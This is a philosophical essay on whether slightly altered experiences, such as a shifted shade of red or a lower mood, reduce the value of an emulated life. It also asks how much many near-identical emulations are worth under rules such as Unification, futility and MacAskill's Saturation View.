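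A lifelong change of mood is much harder to dismiss. If a faint gloom took 1% off the value of every moment, then over sixty years Alice would lose the equivalent of about 219 days. The isolation clause excludes side effects, but here the harm is the change itself, so she would lose as much even if the designers kept her friendships, her work and everything she does the same. With red, they can at least try to change the shade without changing how much she enjoys it. A lower mood is by definition less pleasant, and it affects her whether or not she is looking at anything.

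Kent could correctly reply that a life worth 99 is almost as good as a life worth 100, which is all the continuity principle requires. But that does not make the loss negligible to Alice, just as losing the last seven months of her life would not be negligible to her.

"Sufficiently small" also cannot mean too small to notice. Alice might never detect a lifelong 1% drop in her mood, because she cannot compare it with the mood she would otherwise have had. For her to lose less than a week's worth of value over sixty years, the gloom would have to reduce the value of each moment by less than about 0.03%. If she enjoys red for only ten minutes a day, a shift in her reds could reduce the value of those minutes by more than 4% and still keep her total loss under a week.

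For moods, then, "sufficiently small" has to mean a small loss of welfare, so Kent's claim is just the truism that a small loss of welfare is small. His claim about red is more informative, because we can measure the shift in steps of colour and then ask how much it reduces welfare.

How much a lower mood matters also depends on what else has value besides pleasure. If half the value of each moment came simply from being conscious, Alice would lose the equivalent of about 110 days from a 1% drop in the other half. On van der Deijl's theory the loss could exceed 219 days, because his other goods count for less when there is less pleasure. For example, suppose the pleasure in her life is worth 100 points and the other goods add one point for every point of pleasure above 50, for a total of 150. If pleasure falls to 99, the other goods fall from 50 to 49 and the total falls to 148, a loss of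 1.3%, or about 292 days.

The table applies each theory to three lifelong changes. The less pleasant red reduces Alice's pleasure by 1% during the six hours a day in which she sees red, and the lower mood reduces it by 1% at every moment.

| Theory | Different red, same valence | Red slightly less pleasant | Mood slightly lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No loss | 55 days | 219 days |
| Desire theory | No loss, unless she wants her old reds | As much as she minds losing the pleasure | As much as she minds feeling worse, which for most people is a lot |
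| Objective list that includes pleasure | A tiny loss or gain in accuracy, if accuracy counts | 55 days multiplied by pleasure's share of the value | 219 days multiplied by pleasure's share of the value |
| Van der Deijl's theory, with the numbers above | Little or no loss | 73 days | 292 days |
| Half of value from being conscious, half from pleasure | No loss | 27 days | 110 days |

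## Ways a small change could make a large difference

Most of these estimates add up small losses from separate moments. But the value of some things depends on how their parts fit together, so it can't be calculated that way. A pianist who plays C, E and F sharp instead of C, E and G moves one finger by one key. F sharp is as pleasant as G on its own, but the chord is ugly. If a life is like a chord, a slight change in one part might lower the value of the whole by far more than it lowers the value of the part.

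### Wholes and their parts

G. E. Moore called such things organic unities. As Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) explain in *Value Superiority*, Moore took the value of a whole to be the sum of the values of its parts plus a further amount, u, that belongs to the whole as such:

V(W) = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ + u

This further amount is positive in the pleasant chord and negative in the ugly one, even though the separate notes are equally good in both.

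If lives are organic unities, adding up the value of their moments can give the wrong total. The continuity principle could still be true, because it requires only that the value of the whole changes little when the whole changes little. To violate it, u would have to change greatly when a part changed slightly. The chord is not an example of that, because a semitone is several times the smallest difference in pitch that people can hear. If a violinist slid slowly from G down to F sharp, the chord would gradually turn sour. Small errors often do no harm. Piano tuners leave the E in a C major chord about a seventh of a semitone sharper than the purest interval, and most people still enjoy the chord.

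The lifelong shift moves all of Alice's reds together, so they still suit one another, and a three-step shift changes their distances from other colours by at most three steps. This makes the shift more like an orchestra tuning slightly above standard pitch, as many European orchestras do, than like a wrong note, which sounds wrong because the other notes have stayed where they were. A wrong note is a better comparison for a brief glitch, in which one patch of red flickers while the rest of the scene stays the same.

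The shift might still spoil some wholes in which the exact red matters, such as paintings and sunsets. Suppose that 2% of the value of Alice's emulated life comes from such things, and that the shift completely ruins half of them. She then loses 1% of her life's value. That would be a serious loss, but it is hard to believe that three barely noticeable steps could ruin half of all paintings. Old varnish yellows many famous paintings by more than that, and people still love them.

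A small change could more plausibly do harm by clashing with a memory. If Alice's grandmother's coat no longer looks as she remembers it, the mismatch might spoil something she treasures. But that would be a significant consequence for her experience, so the isolation clause rules it out.

### Thresholds and superior goods

Some goods are all or nothing, so a small change can decide whether a person gets them. Suppose that railways in Alice's simulated world require drivers to pass a colour test, which she would just have passed with her ordinary reds. The shift makes her fail, and she never gets the career she wanted. The slight change in how red looks makes a large difference to her life, but only because it changes what she can do. Nearly every such threshold affects Alice through her abilities, attention or feelings, and Kent's clause excludes any significant effect on her experience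 that comes about in these ways.

The clause would not exclude a threshold in value itself. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz study one kind, which they call value superiority. One good is strongly superior to another if one unit of it is better than any number of units of the other, and weakly superior if some number of its units, perhaps a large one, is better than any number of units of the other. They quote Derek Parfit, who compares a "Century of Ecstasy" with an endless life in which the only good things are muzak and potatoes. Parfit claims the century is better, although every day of the endless life is worth living.

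If a year with ordinary reds were strongly superior to a year with shifted reds, no number of extra years could compensate Alice for the shift, so it would make no sense to measure her loss in days.

One can get from ecstasy to potatoes by making life slightly worse many times. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that whether at least one of these steps must lead to something so much worse that no amount of it could match what came before depends on how values combine. In their example, the first units of three goods, A, B and C, are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each extra unit of a good adds half as much value as the unit before.

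| Good | One unit | Two units | Three units | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One unit of A is better than any number of units of C, because the total value of C can never reach 5. But three units of B are better than one of A, and three of C are better than one of B. So A is strongly superior to C, although A is not strongly superior to B, and B is not strongly superior to C.

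Weak superiority cannot be spread out in this way. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the first good in a series is weakly superior to the last, some good in the series must be weakly superior to the next one. In the example this happens at both steps. Two units of A are worth 7.5, which no amount of B can match, and two units of B are worth 4.5, which no amount of C can match. The proof assumes that any two things can be compared and that "at least as good as" is transitive.

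The example also breaks Weak Independence, a principle many people would accept, which says that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse. Three units of B are better than one of A, and two units of C are as good as one of B. Under Weak Independence, replacing each of the three Bs with two Cs would give six Cs that are better than one A, but six Cs are worth just under 4. Cato (2026) shows in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* that if the principle holds and the first good in a series is even weakly superior to the last, then at some step a single unit of one good must be better than any number of units of the next.

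These results would be awkward for Kent if ordinary reds were superior to very different ones. Imagine a series of lives in which red things look one step greener each time, until tomatoes look green. If a year of the first life were weakly superior to a year of the last, then at some point in the series, enough years with one shade would be better than any number of years with the next. Given Weak Independence, a single year would be enough, even though most people would struggle to tell the two shades apart.

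But it is hard to see why the first life would be superior to the last in this sense. Alice is dying at 21, and she would surely rather have a thousand years in which tomatoes look green than one year in which they look red. If the first life is not superior to the last, the theorems give no reason to expect any life in the series to be superior to the next.

Weak superiority would also do less damage than its definition suggests, because, as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out, something can be weakly superior to a thing that is only slightly worse. Suppose that n years with ordinary reds are worth

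100 × (1 − 2^(−n/20))

so that every twenty years add half as much as the twenty before, and that shifted reds take 0.01% off the total. A life with shifted reds can then never reach 99.99, however long it lasts, while a life with ordinary reds passes that figure after 266 years. Ordinary reds are therefore weakly superior. Yet the two sixty-year lives are worth 87.5 and about 87.49, which is just the sort of difference Kent expects.

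### Fragile value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of giving a powerful AI the wrong goals, argues in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that a single error can destroy almost everything of value. He imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom replays one excellent experience forever. Another cares about the feeling of discovery but not about discovering anything, so it has the feeling without learning anything. A third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. He writes that in such cases "a single blow and all value shatters", though he adds that not every blow would do this.

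He has also compared value to a telephone number, as Issawiki's *One wrong number problem* records. His number has ten digits, but someone who dials nine of them correctly may not reach a person 90% similar to him.

The examples in the essay all leave something out entirely. Katja Grace makes this objection in *but exactly how complex and fragile*, comparing such errors to describing a face and forgetting that faces have nostrils. She expects that a slightly inaccurate picture of human values, learned from many examples, would lose much less. The shifted red is a slight inaccuracy of this kind. Alice still sees and enjoys red, and nothing is missing from her life.

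The telephone comparison also fails because neighbouring shades of red look alike, whereas people with neighbouring numbers are no more alike than people with distant ones, so dialling a number that is one digit off is no better than dialling one that is far off. The comparison would suit Alice's program better, since one wrong character might crash it or leave her blind. But Kent measures the distance between lives by what they are like to live, so a blind Alice's life is far from a sighted Alice's.

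The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky as claiming that if someone had an exact definition of worthwhile happiness and began to alter it slightly, the value of what an AI created from it would fall rapidly. Carlsmith takes the reasoning to be that two definitions might agree closely about familiar lives but disagree about strange ones. An AI that searches everything possible for the highest score on the wrong definition will probably end up among the strange cases, where a high score no longer indicates real value.

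This argument depends on an extreme search, but Alice's shifted life doesn't come from one. The designers start with the life she would have had and change the reds. Carlsmith also asks how far the reasoning would extend. Two people who agree that only pleasure matters might have slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and if value were that fragile, each would have to regard the other's ideal future as worthless.

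### From red to green in a hundred steps

The series of lives that ends with green tomatoes can also be used against Kent without appealing to superiority. He thinks a life with slightly shifted reds is worth almost as much as an ordinary one. If so, a life with reds shifted slightly further should be worth almost as much as that one, and so on. Suppose a hundred barely noticeable steps are enough to make tomatoes look green. Kent may then seem forced to accept that the last life is worth almost as much as the first.

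Small losses add up along a chain, so each life can be worth almost as much as the one before it even if the last is worth much less than the first. If each of a hundred steps loses at most 0.01% of the first life's value, the total loss is at most 1%. If the last life is worth only half as much as the first, at least one step must lose 0.5% or more. Someone who is sure that the last life is worth half as much therefore has to reject the 0.01% limit for at least one step, but every loss can still be fairly small.

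Small losses can add up to the loss of all of a life's value, as they would if a glitch spoiled every second of Alice's life. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, assumes more generally that a finite series of slight differences connects any two levels of welfare. His examples are a minor pain and the loss of a minute or two of life.

We also can't tell from the chain where the losses fall. Suppose each of the first 40 steps loses 0.01%, each of the next 20 loses 2.4%, and each of the last 40 loses 0.04%, for a total of 50%. Perhaps food looks fine to Alice for the first 40 steps, then begins to look rotten, and by step 60 looks about as bad as it ever will. If her experience shifted three steps from her ordinary reds, she would lose 0.03%, the equivalent of 6.6 days. If it shifted three steps between steps 40 and 60, she would lose 7.2%, or more than four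 years.

Kent's formula applies one limit to every pair of lives, so in this case it would have to allow a 7.2% loss from any three-step shift. His remark about a slightly different red is easier to defend than the formula, because the remark requires only that value falls slowly near the reds people ordinarily see.

It also matters how Alice's experience changes from red to green. If only her reds change, they end up looking just like her greens, and she can no longer tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones by colour. No single step need have a significant side effect, but the hundred steps together make her red–green colour-blind. The isolation clause can therefore hold at every step but fail for the series as a whole, in which case Kent's claim does not cover the last life. Even then, hardly anyone would think colour blindness halves the value of a life.

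If all her hues rotate together, she can still tell red things from green ones. If she also came to enjoy her food as much as before, a hedonist would find no loss to divide among the hundred steps. Grush and colleagues' two subjects had begun to enjoy their food as much as before within a week.

### Shades that nobody can tell apart

The chain argument becomes harder to answer if it starts from a stronger assumption. Suppose that the designers use 200 half-steps, each too small for Alice to detect. Two lives with reds she could never tell apart may seem exactly equal in value. If each life is exactly equal in value to the next, the last must be worth exactly as much as the first.

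The lives at the two ends of such a series can differ in value only if at least one step along it changes the value. This is easy to miss if we treat "indistinguishable" as if it worked like "equal". For example, three reds might each be 0.6 of a just-noticeable difference from the next. Alice cannot reliably tell the first from the second, or the second from the third, but she can tell the first from the third because they are 1.2 just-noticeable differences apart.

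That much follows from how researchers define a just-noticeable difference. Philosophers disagree about whether the same holds for how things look. *Phenomenal Sorites and Conceptualism* (Mandik, 2010) lists Goodman, Deutsch, Hellie and Pelling among those who accept that it does. "Sorites" comes from the Greek for a heap, after an ancient puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing every grain does.

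Delia Graff Fara (2001), in *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites*, argues for the opposite view. She thinks it a truism that if two things look the same, the way one looks is the way the other looks. It follows that if A looks the same as B, and B looks the same as C, then A looks the same as C. So in a series that runs from red to green, at least one pair of neighbours must look different, even if nobody can point to the pair.

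A defender of the older view could reply that this makes people strangely ignorant of their own experience. Alice might compare every pair of neighbours under perfect light, for as long as she liked, and never find the pair that looked different to her. Fara's supporters can answer that people's ability to tell things apart is limited, so there is no reason they should notice every difference in how things look to them. The defender can add that Fara has to show that no genuine set of three shades is possible, since a single one would refute her.

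Speaks (2009) points out in *Intentionalism and phenomenal continua* that if there is any series of shades in which neighbours seem the same but the ends seem different, there is also one with only three members. These are the first shade, the earliest shade that seems different from it, and the shade just before that one. Many people find it obvious that long series of this kind are possible, but Speaks thinks it much less obvious that three such experiences could exist.

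Kent does not have to choose between Fara and her opponents. If Fara is right, some half-steps change how red looks to Alice without her being able to detect it, and her life may lose a little value at those steps. If Fara's opponents are right, lives that seem the same to Alice may still differ slightly in value, because the differences show up when she compares either life with a third. Either view is a problem only for someone who insists that indistinguishable lives have exactly the same value, and Kent wrote of "almost exactly the same value".

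Fara's own account of continuous colour change resembles Kent's formula, which allows a small difference in value at every step. In a passage that *Tolerance and Continuity* (2009) reproduces, she denies that narrow strips of a colour must look uniform for it to appear to change continuously. It is enough that, for any amount of change, there are strips so narrow that the colour seems to change by less than that amount within them.

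Both versions of the chain argument depend on each life having an exact value, which Parfit doubted. In an example that Arrhenius quotes, being a writer might be no better for you than being a doctor, and being a doctor no better than being a slightly less successful writer. Yet being the more successful writer is clearly better than being the less successful one. If a shift weakens some paintings for Alice and strengthens others, neighbouring lives may be only roughly comparable in the same way. No life would then be worse than the one before it, but the last could still be worse than the first. It would not follow that some step must lose 0.5%, because the losses would have no exact sizes to add up.

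### What a critic would have to show

To reject Kent's claim about red, a critic has to find a loss that the isolation clause doesn't exclude. The clause already excludes failed colour tests, spoiled memories and unappetising food if they matter to Alice's experience. The loss also has to occur within a few steps of her ordinary reds. A sharp fall in value halfway to green would count against Kent's general formula but not against his claim about red.

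The loss at each moment must also be fairly large. If Alice sees red for six hours a day, a shift of three steps would have to lower the value of each of those moments by 4% to lower the value of her life by 1%.

The critic would then have to explain why value falls so steeply at that point. People with normal colour vision already differ by more than one just-noticeable difference for some lights, and probably for some reds. If the fall came at a fixed shade, some of them would already be past it, and some cataract patients would cross it when surgery changed how they see colours. Nobody has reported such a fall in value. The critic could say instead that the fall comes at a different shade for each person, depending on what she is used to. But then the harm seems to be that she misses her old reds, which is a side effect of the change.

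The critic has a better case under desire theories, because the isolation clause does not exclude a frustrated wish that Alice never notices. If she would give up ten of her sixty years to keep her reds exactly as they are, then on a theory that counts such wishes at full strength, even a tiny shift removes a sixth of her life's value. That would make Kent's claim false for her, though few people would give up so many years.

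## Many emulations that differ only in their reds

Suppose no critic can show this, and a slightly different red barely reduces the value of Alice's life. Kent's conclusion about large numbers of emulations still depends on his further assumption that the value of a group, unlike a count of paint shades, does not jump when its members change slightly.

### A premise about sets of lives

Kent writes V(L₁, …, L_N) for the value of N lives taken together, and hopes to bound it using the value of one of the lives and the distances between them. He doesn't work out the bound, but his argument needs roughly the premise that two sets of N lives have almost the same total value if the lives in one set can be paired one-to-one with lives in the other that differ only slightly in experience.

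In the premise, "almost the same" has to mean that all the alterations together change the total value by only a small percentage, however many copies there are. Suppose one Alice is worth 1, and any number of identical Alices are also worth 1 together. If the premise allowed each alteration to add 0.1% of the value of one life, altering a thousand copies could double the total, and altering a million could multiply it by about a thousand.

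This premise follows if the total value is the sum of the values of the individual lives, because if each life loses at most 0.03%, so does the total. It needs further argument only if copies are worth less than different lives. The total then depends on how alike the lives are, and it might jump when they stop being identical. Whether it jumps depends on why copies add so little.

### Parfit on division

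Kent looks for a view about copies in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of a person's brain into two bodies, each of which wakes up with that person's memories and character. In another case, a machine scans and destroys someone, then builds a replica in each of two other places. Parfit denied that dividing in this way is as bad as death, even though the original person can't be two people and has no reason to identify with one rather than the other. He thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, and someone who divides has it with two future people, while someone who dies has it with none.

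Kent asks whether Parfit thought two future lives were worth the same as one. Parfit noted that the two new lives together would be twice as long as the rest of his own, and allowed that this might be a reason to prefer division. Yet he concluded that division was "about as good as ordinary survival", slightly better for some people and slightly worse for others. The extra years can't have counted for much, and Kent is surprised that Parfit never explains why. Kent thinks the passages suggest that Parfit leaned towards replication futility, at least as an approximation.

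The passages give it little support. As Kent points out, Parfit's two successors live in the same world, where they might upset each other's friends or fulfil two ambitions that one person could not combine, so several gains and losses affect the comparison. Parfit was also asking how good division is for the person who divides, whereas the value of many Alices concerns how good the world is. And his successors go on to lead different lives. If his verdict applied to the value of the world, two quite different lives would be worth about as much as one whenever they began as the same person. That is a much stronger claim than futility about exact copies.

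Parfit's verdict fits better with the claim that people have little selfish reason to want copies of themselves. Kent similarly says he might be happy to be promised an extra year as an emulation, but his gratitude for exact repetitions of that year on other computers would be "at best muted".

### One experience or two

Futility would have a firmer basis if identical copies shared a single experience. In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) asks how many experiences there are when two brains are in exactly the same conscious state. On the view he calls Duplication, there are two experiences that are exactly alike, like two prints of one photograph. On the view he calls Unification, both brains produce a single experience. This question is separate from that of personal identity, because two people might share one experience, or one person might have two exactly similar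 experiences at once.

Bostrom argues for Duplication. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so a hedonist has no reason to object to making the copy. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing somebody could be less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists elsewhere.

He adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case chance alone will produce every possible state of a human brain somewhere. If Unification is also true, every possible pain and pleasure exists whatever anyone does, so nobody can cause either.

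Unification would also undermine scientific evidence in such a universe. Cosmologists measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as 2.7 kelvin. Somewhere in an infinite universe, faulty instruments will give a reading of 3.1. If the true temperature is 2.7, correct readings far outnumber faulty ones, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence. But Unification counts all identical experiences as one. There are presumably as many possible experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7, so experiences of the two readings would be equally common whatever the true temperature was.

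Bostrom's last argument is that Unification makes your experience depend on brains in distant galaxies. At 10:32 tonight, your brain might enter a state that no other brain is ever in, and start producing experience of its own for the first time. At 10:34, it might enter a state that already exists elsewhere, and stop doing so.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom could find. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap small matching parts until each brain's matter has moved to the other end. If you are one of these brains, no single swap seems to move you, yet you end up at the other end. Zuboff concluded that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, and that it doesn't matter whether we say the brains changed places or exchanged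 their matter.

Bostrom also answers Kent's puzzle about a computer whose wires one imagines split lengthwise. He thinks one experience becomes two when someone slides insulation between the halves of every wire, so that each half could respond differently if it received different inputs. Merely imagining the split changes nothing. In some cases in between, he argues, the number of experiences is a fraction.

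Bostrom's arguments from copied pain and an infinite universe also count against futility without Unification, though he doesn't use them that way. Suppose two Alices have separate experiences, but repeating her life adds nothing because the universe already contains it. If the universe is infinite, it already contains Alice's life, so emulating her even once would add nothing. A defender of futility could count only the lives in some region, such as our galaxy, but it is hard to see why the boundary should matter.

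Whether futility extends to Alices with different reds depends on the reason for accepting it. If copies add nothing because they share one experience, futility applies only to exact copies. Any difference in how red looks, however small, gives the shifted Alice her own experience, so two runs that were together worth one life become worth two, and the premise about sets of lives is false. But if copies add nothing because the good in Alice's life already exists, the premise is natural, since a life with slightly different reds contains almost nothing good that the ordinary one lacks.

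Kent describes both routes to futility but doesn't distinguish them when he extends futility to near-identical emulations. He could reply that the jump is a reason to reject Unification, though someone convinced of Unification on other grounds could accept the jump.

### A thousand Alices

Putting numbers on the case shows how far the rules disagree. Suppose that there are 1,000 emulations of Alice, and that:

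- each life is worth 1 on its own, whichever red it contains
- each life lasts 60 years, or 1.9 billion seconds, and every second is equally good
- Alice sees something red in 30% of those seconds, a little over seven hours a day
- the universe is finite and contains no other Alice.

At first all the emulations are identical. Then each gets its own red, noticeably different from all the others, and nothing else changes. If reds can vary in hue, lightness and vividness, a thousand of them can fit within about six just-noticeable differences of Alice's own. The last column gives the totals if the emulations are identical except for a different one-second glitch in each.

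| Rule | All identical | Each with its own red | Each with its own glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unification of whole lives | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unification of moments | 1 | about 301 | about 1.0000005 |
| Futility with the premise about sets | 1 | slightly more than 1 | slightly more than 1 |
| Saturating rule | about 999 | about 999 | about 999 |

Unification of whole lives merges two lives only if they match from beginning to end, so a single glitch separates them. Unification of moments merges whatever moments match, as in Bostrom's example of a brain that has its own experience for only two minutes. If a share p of the moments in each of N lives is different from every other life, the total is

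(1 − p) + pN

With N = 1,000 and p = 0.3, this comes to 300.7. A one-second glitch in each life adds only 1,000 seconds to the 1.9 billion in a single life.

Unification of moments therefore supports Kent's view of the glitch but not of the lifelong shift, which it makes worth 300 extra lives. The gap could be even larger on the structural view of colour, on which changing red slightly changes every other colour too. If Alice always had some colour in view while awake, none of her sixteen waking hours would match those of another copy, and the total would be about 667.

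The fourth rule has no exact figure because Kent doesn't say how much a given difference may add. The saturating rule gives a total of

Kx / (x + K)

where x is the sum of the separate values and K is the most that lives of one kind can ever be worth together. With K = 1,000,000, a thousand Alices are worth about 999. The rule treats all the Alices as one kind of life whatever their reds, so changing the reds makes no difference.

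A bet can test these rules against people's intuitions. The computer engineer Wei Dai, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, imagines learning that everyone lives in a simulation running identically on 100 servers. The operators have almost run out of money, and they can either keep one server for certain or take a bet with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. Simple addition makes the two options equally good, since both preserve one copy on average. Wei Dai would keep one server and expects that most people would too. Futility supports this choice, because it makes the bet only a hundredth as good as keeping one server for certain.

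Suppose that people's reds differ slightly from one server to the next. According to Unification of whole lives, the bet is then exactly as good as keeping one server, so people who strongly preferred certainty should become indifferent. It is hard to believe that a few shades of red could make this difference, which supports Kent's premise about sets of lives. The bet is weaker evidence for futility itself, since many people would also choose to save one world for certain if the hundred worlds were completely different, perhaps because they dread losing everyone.

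### The Saturation View

The saturating rule simplifies a theory in *The Saturation View*, a draft from the research organisation Forethought. The philosopher Will MacAskill published it in April 2026, based on joint work with Christian Tarsney. The draft compares a world of varied, excellent lives with a world of the same size in which everyone lives the single best of those lives. MacAskill thinks the varied world is better, although almost all prominent theories in population ethics imply the opposite.

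The theory arranges possible types of experience so that similar types are close together. MacAskill pictures them as a colour wheel with a tiny light aimed at each point. A good experience sends current to its own light and to those nearby. Each increase in current brightens a light by less than the one before, and no light can exceed a maximum brightness. Bad experiences have their own lights, which work the same way. The value of a world is the total brightness of the good lights minus that of the bad ones.

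Suppose that good experience i has type tᵢ and welfare uᵢ. In the simplest version of the theory, the current at a point s is

I⁺(s) = Σ uᵢ × κ(d(tᵢ, s) / R(uᵢ))

Here d is the distance between two types, and R is how far the experience's influence reaches. The function κ is 1 at distance zero and falls to 0 at the edge of that reach. With I⁻ for the matching sum over bad experiences, the value of the world is

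V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

The function φ turns current into brightness, rising from 0 towards 1. C(s) is the most value available at point s, μ measures the size of each region, and the integrals sum over all the types.

A toy version has nine types in a three-by-three grid, with φ(x) = x/(x + 1). Each good experience counts towards its own square and the neighbouring ones, including diagonals. Copies of a type in the middle of a side count towards six squares, so their total stays below 6 however many there are, while a varied population can approach 9. The saturating rule for the thousand Alices uses the same curve, but reaches half its maximum at a million lives instead of one.

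Forethought's draft favours a curve that stays almost straight for longer, such as

φ(x) = x / (1 + xᵏ)^(1/k)

With k = 10, the curve is still within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line at half the maximum. If it is stretched in the same way, a thousand Alices are worth almost exactly 1,000 and a million are worth about 933,000, compared with 500,000 on the simpler curve.

The discount becomes severe only for enormous numbers. On the simpler curve, a billion identical Alices are worth about 999,000, whereas a billion people whose lives have nothing in common are worth nearly a billion. This agrees with Kent's intuition that a billion different people are better than a billion Alices, but the second Alice still has value.

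In a May 2026 follow-up, also titled *The Saturation View*, MacAskill discusses a case almost identical to the shifted red. Readers had compared his theory to Scott Alexander's story "Answer to Job", in which God explains that two people in perfect bliss are just one person. MacAskill treats the story's view as Unification combined with simple addition. He then imagines copying a happy life but changing the shade of an object in the background. On the story's view, an exact copy adds nothing, but one with the changed shade adds essentially as much as the first life. On the Saturation View, both copies add almost as much as the first life.

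MacAskill had tried basing the Saturation View on Unification, but was dissatisfied because the best possible future would then contain huge numbers of lives that differed only in unimportant details. So he agrees with Kent that near-copies are worth about as much as exact copies, but he rejects futility and thinks two blissful copies are much better than one.

### Counting interests and information

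Two other papers from 2026 discuss copies of AI systems, and their rules also apply to Alice. In *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026) count interests instead of experiences. They define a self by what it attributes to itself, what it remembers, what it believes about itself and what it aims for. Two systems are the same self to the extent that these contents are similar and affect behaviour in similar ways. Each running copy is a separate candidate for moral concern, but copies with nearly the same contents share the same interests, so a thousand copies do not have a thousand times as much at stake as one.

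How red looks to Alice would hardly affect any of these contents unless she had memories, beliefs or wishes about the exact shade. A thousand Alices with different reds would therefore have almost the same interests, and because similarity comes in degrees, changing their reds would cause no sudden change in how much the copies count. But Yoshizawa and Kanai assume that a self's welfare depends on its goals and commitments. They accept that if welfare depends on experience, each copy may have to count separately. Their argument therefore supports discounting the copies on a desire theory of welfare, but not on hedonism.

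In *Eigenism* (2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks asks what a copied AI has reason to care about. He weights each being's well-being by how much of the AI's pattern of information the being carries. If n copies hold the same piece of information, each gets 1/n of the credit for it. On this weighting, an AI that makes a thousand identical copies of itself and later deletes 999 loses nothing it has reason to care about. Hendrycks compares this to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, which would leave the play intact.

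Suppose the way red looks makes up 0.01% of the information in Alice's pattern. If the designers deleted a shifted Alice but kept the ordinary one running, the shifted Alice would lose 0.01% of what Hendrycks thinks she has reason to care about. This loss grows smoothly as the copies diverge. Kent thinks value also varies smoothly, but Hendrycks is describing an agent's own concerns, not the value of the world. His measure also counts trivial information. If each Alice memorised a different, very long list of random digits, these lists could outweigh everything the copies had in common.

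### Repeated suffering

The case against futility is strongest when the lives are bad. If a thousand identical Alices are in agony, futility implies that adding the other 999 to the first makes the world no worse. Unification of whole lives implies, more strangely, that a torturer could avoid almost all the harm by matching the victims' reds exactly, since the total would be −1 if they all saw the same red and −1,000 if each saw a different one. The premise about sets of lives rules this out, because changing the reds should hardly affect how bad the torture is. Repeated suffering is therefore a reason to reject futility and keep the premise.

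A good life is good for the person living it every time, just as pain is bad for the victim every time. This is a reply to a defender of futility who applies it only to good lives, perhaps because a good life, like a poem, might need to exist only once. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, makes this reply with a goldfish that remembers only the last thirty seconds. The fish takes two minutes to swim around a ring-shaped pool and enjoys each identical lap as if it were new. Schwitzgebel thinks that the fish would still want to go round again if someone explained the situation, and that stopping the fish would harm it. He concludes that repetition adds value, though perhaps less than the first time.

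One can answer that the fish is already swimming and wants to continue, whereas nobody is disappointed if a second Alice never starts. This answer doesn't apply to a second run that has already started. Suppose the operators switch it off when Alice is 40. The first run already included the rest of her life, so futility implies that nothing of value is lost, although this Alice had forty more good years ahead of her.

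The Saturation View avoids these problems for small numbers, since a thousand identical lives of agony count as about −999, but the problems return for very large numbers. Under the simpler curve, if a billion such lives already existed, one more would count for only about a millionth as much as the first. Forethought's draft calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and treats the difficulty with very bad worlds as the strongest argument against the theory. Adding up suffering without any discount would avoid the problem. But the theory limits how much good there can be, so enough barely bad lives would then outweigh any amount of bliss.

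### Variety that benefits nobody

Elliott Thornley raised a different objection to the Saturation View, arguing that nobody benefits from variety across separate lives. The Saturation View conflicts with the Pareto principle, by which one outcome is better than another if the same people exist in both and it is better for some of them and worse for none.

Suppose a billion isolated Alices all have the best life the designers can offer. The designers could give each Alice a different career, home and circle of friends, but every life would be 1% worse. No Alice would gain anything from the variety, because none knows about the others. Yet if the new lives were different enough, the total under the saturating rule would rise from about 999,000 to about 990 million.

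MacAskill accepts that his theory violates the principle. He replies that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about what is good for each person. Anyone who thinks art or the natural environment has value of its own must also reject the strict principle. He points out that people would choose a long life of varied, wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even though this makes some moments of their lives less good.

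However, the same person has all the experiences within one life, while nobody lives the lives of all the Alices. MacAskill replies that utilitarians have long denied that the boundaries between people matter so much. This reply will persuade utilitarians, but someone who thinks each person has a separate claim to a good life can reasonably reject it.

Slightly different reds hardly raise this problem on the Saturation View, because they add too little value to ever justify making the Alices noticeably worse off. Unification of whole lives could justify making them worse off. If the designers could give a thousand identical Alices different reds only by halving the value of every life, the total value would still rise from 1 to 500.

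One can also argue that variety does benefit people. In *Individuality as Difference*, Kahane (2024) imagines a population of "Identicals", who share a personality, past and current thoughts, although nobody copied or coerced them. Their lives may be happy, free and full of achievement, but Kahane thinks being indistinguishable from everyone else is bad for each of them. If that is true of isolated copies, a thousand Alices are not worth 1 each, and different careers might make their lives better, though different reds probably would not. Kahane thinks that being different is good for people only when the differences are differences in value, which excludes mere eccentricity.

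### A machine looking for cheap variety

The machine Kent worries about, which mass-produces emulated lives, provides a practical test of these rules. Under Unification of whole lives, the machine could make every copy of Alice count in full by changing one pixel for one second. Under Unification of moments, the change would have to last. The machine could raise the value of a thousand Alices with different reds from 301 to 1,000 by keeping something red in view at every moment. Under Futility and the premise about sets, both changes would add almost no value.

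Under the saturating rule, the machine would have no need to vary Alice's reds at first, because exact copies are worth almost as much as new lives. Suppose that emulating someone with a very different life costs twice as much as running Alice again. The machine would then make about 414,000 copies of Alice before emulating anyone else became better value, though Kent may still think that is too many.

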